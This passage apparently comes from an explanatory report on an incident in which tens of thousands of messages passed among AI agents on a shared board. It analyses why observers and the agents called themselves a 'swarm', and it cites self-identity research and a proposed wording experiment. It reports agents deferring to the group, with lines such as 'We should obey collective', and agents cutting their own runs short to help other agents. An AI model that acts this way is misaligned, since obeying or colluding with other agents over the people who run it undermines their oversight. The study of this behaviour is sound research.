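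Grinbaum also explains why observers so readily see a single mind. In the ancient Jewish Book of the Watchers, two hundred angels become one band with one plan by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents had no such founding moment, but within days journalists were calling them a "swarm" and a "hive mind". A story with one main character is easier to follow than 70,000 messages. Grinbaum warns that such a story may also draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

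### What the agents meant by "we"

The agents themselves sometimes used the word "swarm". *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a blog post about the incident, suggests that this could have changed their behaviour. It cites *The Artificial Self*, in which Douglas and colleagues found that a language model may identify with its weights file, a single running copy, a character or a whole family of models. A conversation partner's views can shift which of these the model identifies with, and this affects what it does. An agent that read about "the swarm" might therefore start to think of itself as a member, defer to the group and write messages that encouraged others to do the same.

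A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that agents helped others in the hope of getting help back. This fits the many agents that wanted information for their own tests. It works less well for agents that helped the group just before their own runs ended, when nobody could repay them. One of those agents described its action as altruistic. But a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so they may have helped out of habit, without expecting repayment or feeling that they belonged to the group.

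The agents' words alone are poor evidence of a shared self-model. As Grinbaum points out, the models learned terms such as "team", "veto" and "sacrifice" from human writing. The word "we" is especially misleading. One agent reasoned that ending its run early would help the "team" but forfeit "our chance". The chance was its own, so "our" referred to a single agent and set it apart from the team. The same is probably true of "We should obey collective", which treats the collective as something separate that "we" obey.

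Researchers could test whether such language matters by running two boards that differ only in wording, with one saying "the collective" and the other "other users". If agents sacrificed more on the first board, the label would be affecting their behaviour. An agent that treated another copy's promise as its own would be a stronger sign of a shared self. PHASEONE[big] had the best opportunity to do this, since it took over the notes of an agent with exactly the same task. It called that agent its predecessor, decided to thank it, and chose a name to tell the two of them apart.
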